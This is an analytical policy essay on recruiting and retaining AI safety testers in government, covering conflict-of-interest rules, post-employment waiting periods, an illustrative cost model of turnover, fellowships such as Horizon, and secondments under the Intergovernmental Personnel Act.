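The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, argued for easier entry into government in a November 2025 report on how the US could bring in AI experts during a crisis, such as the theft of a powerful model. It found that most of the experts the government would need work outside it, and that even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months. A top-level security clearance can take more than a year. The main American law on secondments also excludes for-profit companies, including the frontier labs.

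The institute thought conflict-of-interest rules were a particular barrier for lab staff, because few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service, and restrictions on later work could outlast the service by years. The institute proposed a national reserve of AI experts who would get clearances and train together in advance, then serve briefly when needed. It also suggested opening secondments to private companies, with safeguards against undue influence.

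Having to sell shares is a real obstacle to recruiting reservists. A researcher who has seen how far Anthropic's value rose after Ian Hogarth sold his stake will hesitate to sell theirs. The limits on later work are much less of a deterrent, at least in the United States. Reservists would be subject to the lifetime ban on matters they had worked on, but they could return to their labs the day after their service ended and do any research they liked.

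Supporters of stricter rules can answer that conflicts of interest matter most in a crisis. If someone steals a lab's model, the people who understand it best will be the lab's own staff, who may own shares whose value depends on who gets the blame. The government needs their knowledge, but can ask them to explain the model without giving them a say in the investigation. Cynthia Brown, CREW's senior ethics counsel, argued that people who want to work for the government should leave their companies first. According to The Next Web, Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy told the Guardian that officials who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company soon after leaving government can later weaken the government's position.

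A promise to stay out of certain decisions may also fail to satisfy the public. The safeguards that a British department had approved for Matt Clifford lasted five days after he joined Anthropic. Distrust can also keep people out of government posts. Collin Burns reportedly lost the top job at CAISI because of his past at Anthropic.

Waiting periods are the clearest example of how strict exit rules can deter recruits. Suppose a researcher could earn £300,000 a year at a lab but takes a two-year post at AISI for £145,000 a year, knowing that an unpaid six-month wait will follow. The wait costs £150,000 in lost lab pay, which is like cutting the AISI salary to £70,000 a year. Over ten years at AISI, the same wait would be like a cut to £130,000 a year. The rule would therefore most deter people considering short posts, including the lab researchers whose recent knowledge AISI most needs.

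A short, paid wait would deter fewer people and still protect some secrets. Three months at AISI's maximum salary would cost about £36,000, and AISI could use the time to change any confidential tests the leaver knew about. The British rules already let a department impose such a wait, give the person other work in the meantime, and consider paying them if it has none. AISI could reserve the wait for testers who know a rival lab's unreleased safeguards and let everyone else start their new jobs immediately.

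## How turnover changes the value of a funded public technical post

Every time a tester leaves, whoever pays for the post must pay again to find and train a replacement, so short stays make each year of useful work more expensive. The public may get something back later if the tester makes a lab's models safer. A simple calculation can weigh these effects, but only with illustrative numbers, because nobody appears to have published how long AISI's testers stay or measured what a year of their work is worth. With those numbers, a government could afford to pay about a quarter more to turn a two-year stay into a four-year one. For a fixed budget, short stays would be better value only if a former tester's year at a lab were worth more than half a productive year in government.

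### The price of a productive year

Let T be the number of years a hire stays, r the working time lost to learning the job, and g the value of a productive year in government. Let p be the chance that the hire leaves for a lab and L the number of years they spend there. Finally, s is the value of each lab year above what that person would otherwise have done, and it may be negative. The value of one hire is

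(T − r)g + pLs.

If the post costs c a year while someone holds it and h to fill, the cost of one hire is

cT + h.

The post also stands empty for u years between hires. That costs nothing in salary, but it delays the next person's work.

Suppose that r and u are both half a year and that h is a quarter of c. Each departure then loses 52 weeks of work to learning and vacancy. This is more than the 38 weeks estimated for replacing a typical technology worker, but believable for a job that needs a security clearance. If a tester costs £200,000 a year, including pension and computing, filling the post costs £50,000.

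| Years in post | Cost of one hire | Productive years | Cost per productive year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £250,000 | 0.5 | £500,000 |
| 2 | £450,000 | 1.5 | £300,000 |
| 3 | £650,000 | 2.5 | £260,000 |
| 4 | £850,000 | 3.5 | £243,000 |
| 6 | £1,250,000 | 5.5 | £227,000 |

For each £200,000 spent, a two-year hire gives 0.67 productive years and a four-year hire gives 0.82. If a 25 per cent rise in the yearly cost persuaded the tester to stay for four years instead of two, the hire would cost £1.05 million, or £300,000 per productive year. The employer would break even, because a two-year hire without the rise costs the same per productive year.

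However, the rise is worth paying only if the tester stays for nearly the full four years. If the tester left after three, each productive year would cost £320,000, and the employer would have done better to let people leave. An extra £50,000 is about a third of AISI's top technical salary, but it would close little more than a third of the gap between the middle of AISI's range and the middle of the labs', so it might not double anyone's stay.

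Employers can justify the largest pay increases when these prevent early departures. An employer could raise the yearly cost of a post by up to 75 per cent and still break even if this kept someone for two years instead of one. If it kept someone for six years instead of four, the employer could raise the cost by only 7 per cent.

Cutting the learning time can reduce the cost of a productive year as much as doubling the stay. A researcher who arrives from a lab already knowing how to attack a model's safeguards might lose only a tenth of a year to learning. In a two-year stay, this person would do 1.9 years of productive work at about £237,000 per productive year, slightly less than the figure for a novice who stays four years. An institute can therefore afford short appointments for experienced people more easily than for graduates.

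### When lab work makes up for short stays

Suppose an institute funds one post for ten years. With two-year stays and half-year gaps between them, it makes four hires and gets six productive years. With four-year stays and the same gaps, it makes 2.2 hires on average and gets 7.8 productive years. If half of those who leave join a lab for three years each, former testers also do six years of lab work under the two-year pattern and 3.3 under the four-year one.

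The table adds the two kinds of work together, counting a productive year in government as 1.

| Value of each lab year (s) | Ten-year total with two-year stays | Ten-year total with four-year stays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| 2/3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| −1/2 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| −1 | 0.0 | 4.4 |

If cost is ignored, two-year stays are worth more only if s is more than two thirds of g. But longer stays cost about 5 per cent more over the decade, £1.89 million against £1.8 million, because the post is empty less often. A funder with a fixed budget, who could spend the saving on more posts, should prefer two-year stays once s passes half of g. The threshold falls this far because the two totals are so close in this range that a 5 per cent difference in cost changes which option is better.

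Even half of g would be a high value for s. If OpenAI had not hired a former AISI tester for its safety team, it would usually have hired someone else for the same job. The public gains only the difference between what the two would contribute, and for two good safety researchers that may be far less than half a year's work. The difference could be larger in a job that depends on knowing government, such as deciding what access outside testers get. Audit firms seem to have gained from hiring former inspectors for a similar reason.

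The best argument for a high s is that someone less careful might otherwise take the job. Many of the safety researchers Benton knew at AI companies felt that less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. If they are right, a careful former official might be worth far more than the person the company would otherwise have hired. But researchers who enjoy their work and earn a great deal from it have a strong motive to believe that they are hard to replace.

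Other people in the field doubt that lab safety work is good on balance. Irving wrote in 2024 that it both improves safety and speeds up AI progress. He thought the benefits outweighed the harm in many cases, but the trade-off made him uneasy and he was relieved to leave it behind. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further in a 2026 open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because they can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model.

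If Bengio is right, s could be negative, and each tester who joins a lab would cancel some of the good they did in government. He conceded that lab staff have vastly more information and resources than outsiders. His letter was also a recruitment appeal, since he runs LawZero, a non-profit that needs the same people. He therefore has an interest in the conclusion, though that does not make his argument wrong.

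A funder who cannot settle this dispute has a reason to prefer longer stays. As s goes from 1 to −1, the ten-year value of a post falls from 12 to 0 with two-year stays, but only from 11.1 to 4.4 with four-year stays. The longer stays are worth slightly less if the labs are a good place for former testers, but much more if the labs are a bad one.

### What would have happened anyway

The total so far credits the payment with everything a hire does, although some of that work might be biased and some might have happened without the money. If a productive government year is worth 100 points and a lab year 50, a two-year hire's government work is worth 150 points and the expected lab work 75, for a total of 225.

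The hope of a lab job could make the tester slightly lenient, as it seems to have made American patent examiners. A productive year might then be worth 90 points instead of 100, and the total would fall to 210. The tester's conduct would have to be much worse to make the government work harmful. A lenient report would have to do more damage than no report, for instance by leading ministers to ignore a dangerous model they would otherwise have worried about.

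The tester might also have joined a lab without ever working for government. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic before he joined AISI, so it would be odd to credit AISI with all of his later work at OpenAI. If four in five of the testers who leave for labs would have done the same work there anyway, the average value of a lab year falls from 50 points to 10 and the total falls to 150. If lab work is harmful, the same correction raises the estimated value of the post, because the funder is not responsible for harm that would have happened anyway.

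The next step is to subtract the value of the work the hire gave up. Suppose the tester left a university post where each year of research was worth 40 points. Subtracting 80 points for the two years in government leaves 70. If there was also a 40 per cent chance that the Treasury would have paid for the same person, the foundation can claim credit for only 60 per cent of the 70 points, or 42.

| Correction | Total after it | Can it make the total negative by itself? |
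|---|---|---|
| None | 225 | – |
| Leniency in office | 210 | Only if the biased work is worse than no work |
| The hire might have joined a lab anyway | 150 | No |
| The hire leaves other useful work | 70 | Yes |
| The Treasury might have paid for the same person | 42 | No |

The foundation has spent £450,000 on a post that appeared to be worth the equivalent of 2.25 productive years but was worth only 0.42. If the research the tester gave up was worth 80 points a year instead of 40, the total is −6 points, and the public would have been slightly better off if the tester had stayed at the university.

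Leaving lab work aside, a two-year hire creates less value in government than in other work if a year of that other work is worth more than three quarters of a productive government year. For a four-year hire, the threshold is seven eighths. The threshold is lower for short stays because a two-year hire gives up two full years of other work but does only a year and a half of productive government work.

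If the Treasury would have paid for the post anyway, a foundation's grant for AI testing may only free public money for other uses, such as road repairs. AISI's budget has been growing, so a donor should ask why the government would not pay for the post. Good reasons might be that pay rules forbid it or that the work is too new to have a budget.

Funding a recruit can also do harm by displacing another candidate. If the runner-up would have taken the post, the payment adds only the difference between what the two people would contribute. That difference can be negative, because a brilliant recruit who stays two years can contribute less than a good one who stays four. If a post is filled for ten years by people who each stay two years, they have to be about 30 per cent more productive than people who each stay four to get the same amount of work done. A selection panel that always chose the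 most impressive CV could therefore lower the institute's output.

### Money that did not become filled posts

The calculation assumes that a funded post will be filled. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a British government unit that builds AI tools for the civil service, spent £5 million of its £12 million budget in 2024–25, according to Financial Times figures cited in Fudzilla's *UK's AI 'hit squad' can't hire enough staff* (2025). The department responsible said that recruitment delays were the main cause of the underspend.

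When ministers announced the Incubator for AI in late 2023, they planned a team of 30 on about £5 million a year, as Computer Weekly reported. In February 2024 they promised 70 staff. The unit had just over 40 by September 2024, according to PublicTechnology's *Incubator for AI grows to 40-plus staff* (2024), and 46 by June 2025. It had received a budget for 70 staff but spent what the government had originally planned for 30.

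Low pay is an obvious possible cause. The average salary at i.AI was £67,300, nearly double the civil service median but less than half AISI's ceiling for technical staff. Yet Fudzilla also reported that a recent set of vacancies had attracted nearly 250 applications, so the unit did have candidates, though some may have been unsuitable and the best engineers may not have applied.

Politics and reorganisation also disrupted recruitment, and might have made hiring difficult at any salary. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a minister said that recruitment had paused before the general election and would soon resume. Responsibility for the unit, known as i.AI, had moved from the Cabinet Office to the science department on 1 September. Evidence published by UK Parliament describes a plan to move the budget the following April and the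 staff in June. In between, the government merged i.AI into a new digital service.

Salaries for vacant posts would have used only about a third of the unspent £7 million. The unit spent £3.7 million on salaries for an average of perhaps 43 people, or about £86,000 each, which probably includes pensions and payroll taxes. Filling the other 27 posts for the whole year would have cost about £2.3 million. The department may still be right that vacancies caused the underspend, since the missing staff would also have needed computers and started projects of their own. But some of the £12 million may have been more than the unit could use.

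Another £1 million from a foundation for ordinary salaries would probably have added almost nothing at i.AI that year. Help with interviews or faster vetting could have been worth more. In the ten-year example with two-year stays, cutting each vacancy from six months to three would produce 11 per cent more productive work. This would put unused money into testing, though each productive year would be no cheaper because the institute would also pay salaries for more of the decade.

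AISI pays more and hires faster, so it may find it easier to spend a budget increase, though it too has just gone through a reorganisation. Before adding to AISI's budget, a funder could ask how many of its funded posts are vacant and for how long.

### Fellowships and what fellows do afterwards

A fellowship avoids some of these delays because an outside organisation finds, trains and often pays the candidates. The Horizon Fellowship, the best-known American programme for AI, places experts in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks for up to two years. It had more than 100 current and former fellows by July 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

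A two-year limit looks expensive in the tenure table because, if every fellow left at the end, the government would get a year and a half of productive work from each before starting again with someone new. The programme's value depends a good deal on whether fellows stay in government afterwards and whether they would have joined it without the programme.

Funders have published encouraging figures on whether people in funded posts stay. Founders Pledge's donor evaluation, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme was still in policy or public service, and that all the fellows interviewed said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter it. The evaluators thought it too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence. They were right to be careful, because Horizon had placed only about 50 people at that point, and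 people who owe a programme their job are likely to speak well of it.

"Policy" is also a broad category that could include a policy job at a company. A fellow who leaves government for a think tank counts as a success, even though the government has lost a member of staff. Founders Pledge added that more money could have more impact "without necessarily displacing other funders", but that does not show whether an agency would have hired the same fellow itself.

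A study of older fellowships gives a better idea of how many fellows would have joined the government anyway. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, followed 2,141 applicants to four American programmes, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program. They compared fellows with finalists who did not take part, measuring how each group's careers changed from before the fellowship to after it. In the year after the fellowship ended, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely to have a government job.

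The gap narrowed over time but was still statistically significant eight years after the programme began. Many finalists evidently still wanted to work in government and found another way in, since 57 per cent of them also worked there at some point in later years. The others were more often in universities, consultancies, law firms or software companies.

If the Horizon fellowship has a similar effect, about 30 in every 100 fellows have a government job the following year because of it. An evaluation that counted all 100 would overstate the effect more than threefold. The figure for AI could be higher, because technical experts have better offers elsewhere and might never have applied to government on their own, or lower, because those offers will still be there when the fellowship ends.

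Linos and colleagues did not run a randomised trial, and none of their four programmes specialised in AI. The selectors may have chosen people who were already about to become more committed to government, and a comparison with their earlier careers would not show this. Still, rejected finalists are a much fairer comparison group than graduates in general, and an AI fellowship could copy the method cheaply by tracking the finalists it turns down.

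An effect of 30 points would make fellowships considerably better value. If each extra government job lasts two years and is in the agency where the fellow already works, so that there is nothing new to learn, the average number of productive years per fellow rises by 0.6, from 1.5 to 2.1. A foundation that spent £450,000 on the fellow would then have paid about £214,000 per productive year, less than for an ordinary four-year hire. However, the government pays the salary for the extra 0.6 years, so the fellowship is better value for the foundation than for the public as a whole.

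AI companies also pay for fellows. Meta gave the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, $1 million for a scheme that places experts in public services, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. The money would pay about five people for a year at AISI's top salary. The conflict of interest is limited while the fellows build tools for hospitals and the police, but it would be far more serious if Meta paid the salary of someone who tested its models or its rivals'.

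### Borrowed staff and the donor's interests

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits. The home institution keeps the expert on its payroll, and the government may reimburse it. Agencies can use this to fill a post quickly with someone who would never go through normal federal hiring, which takes 98 days on average.

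Critics say paying for public technical posts can also give donors influence over policy. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes how Jason Matheny, a White House adviser, borrowed Ben Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation which gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. The foundation's main donors were Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round.

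Buchanan helped design limits on the export of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. In 2024 Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, wrote to federal agencies that there were reasonable concerns that borrowed AI experts were "shaping federal policy to benefit their organizations' funders".

Buchanan replied that he had scrupulously followed the legal and ethics rules and had answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He pointed out that the Trump administration had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Washington Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them, in which case the money would not have changed anyone's mind.

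Buchanan's pay arrangement weakens the accusation. The government repaid Georgetown every month for his salary and benefits, so the foundation was not paying him to work in the White House. Anthropic's support for export controls also came years after his appointment, and a company can favour a policy without having bought it. But a borrowed official who expects to return to a think tank has a reason to keep its donor happy, just as a tester on leave from a lab has a reason to favour the lab. Even without proof that Buchanan had acted on this motive, Cruz could argue that the government should avoid creating it.

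In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. This stops him from profiting personally, but a charity that holds the shares still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, could face the same complaint again if it paid for people who test AI models.

A suspected conflict of interest can reduce the value of a post even if the official is honest. Suppose a foundation with Anthropic shares pays for a tester who finds a serious fault in an OpenAI model. OpenAI could dismiss the finding as a rival's work, and ministers might hesitate to act on it. If ministers ignored one useful finding in five for this reason, g would fall by 20 per cent.

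Ordinary public budgets avoid this problem and can keep a post going after a donor loses interest, but they are slow, as i.AI found. Outside money is most useful for a short period when the government needs someone quickly and has not yet created a permanent post. The conflict is easier to manage if the agency chooses the person, publishes who pays, and repays the salary as it did for Buchanan. If the salary is repaid, the outside organisation contributes speed and expertise instead of money, so a donor's grant would achieve more if spent on recruiting and training than on the salary.

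### One more senior researcher at AISI or at a lab

Irving thinks many safety researchers at frontier labs should move to governments or non-profit organisations. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that employing more safety researchers at the labs has diminishing returns. The labs already have many, so if one leaves, the others will pick up some of the work. He thought it would probably be bad if everyone left at once.

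A senior researcher can make an unusual difference at AISI because the institute has few senior staff. Irving said that it finds talented junior people much easier to hire, and that they sometimes need advice from more experienced colleagues. If a research director advises 20 junior colleagues and makes each of them 5 per cent more productive, that adds the work of one more junior colleague, on top of the director's own work. At a lab where junior staff already have several senior people to ask, one more might add only a fifth as much.

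Some of the work is also impossible outside government. Within days of starting at AISI, Irving was helping to word the Seoul Commitments, the safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in 2024, according to his *Reflections on AISI*. A lab researcher could have offered the same technical advice, but someone employed by a company making the promises would have been a poor choice as a neutral drafter. AISI's staff can also use secret intelligence and speak to other governments as officials.

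When Irving was deciding whether to join AISI, he asked many people, and all but one thought it was the better choice. This is not strong evidence, since he chose whom to ask and they may have shared his outlook. After two years in the job he still said AISI was the better choice, though by then he was recruiting for it.

The best answer to Irving is that the labs make the decisions and have the models. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a post by a researcher about to join a lab's safety team, makes this case. The researcher thought that working there would give a detailed understanding of how companies design and release their systems, including the internal politics. Someone inside a lab may also be able to fix a fault the same day, while AISI can only report it.

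Irving accepts part of this. He wrote that some research is easiest inside a company, especially work that needs full-scale training runs or complete access to the newest models' inner workings. For someone who specializes in that work, a year at AISI might be worth less than a year at a lab, even if AISI is very short of senior staff.

Turnover makes Irving's argument harder to sustain. If a researcher leaves a lab for two years and spends the first six months learning the job, each productive year in government must be worth at least a third more than a year at the lab to match the value of staying. Irving stayed about two years. If AISI took a year to find each successor, and each one also stayed two years and needed six months to learn the job, the post would produce a year and a half of full work every three years.

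A director who doubles the value of their own work by helping junior colleagues easily meets that standard, even if they stay only two years, but a specialist who works alone might not. The case for paying a premium is therefore strongest for senior people who will lead and teach others. A funder could test this case by asking AISI how many of its junior staff have no experienced colleague to advise them.
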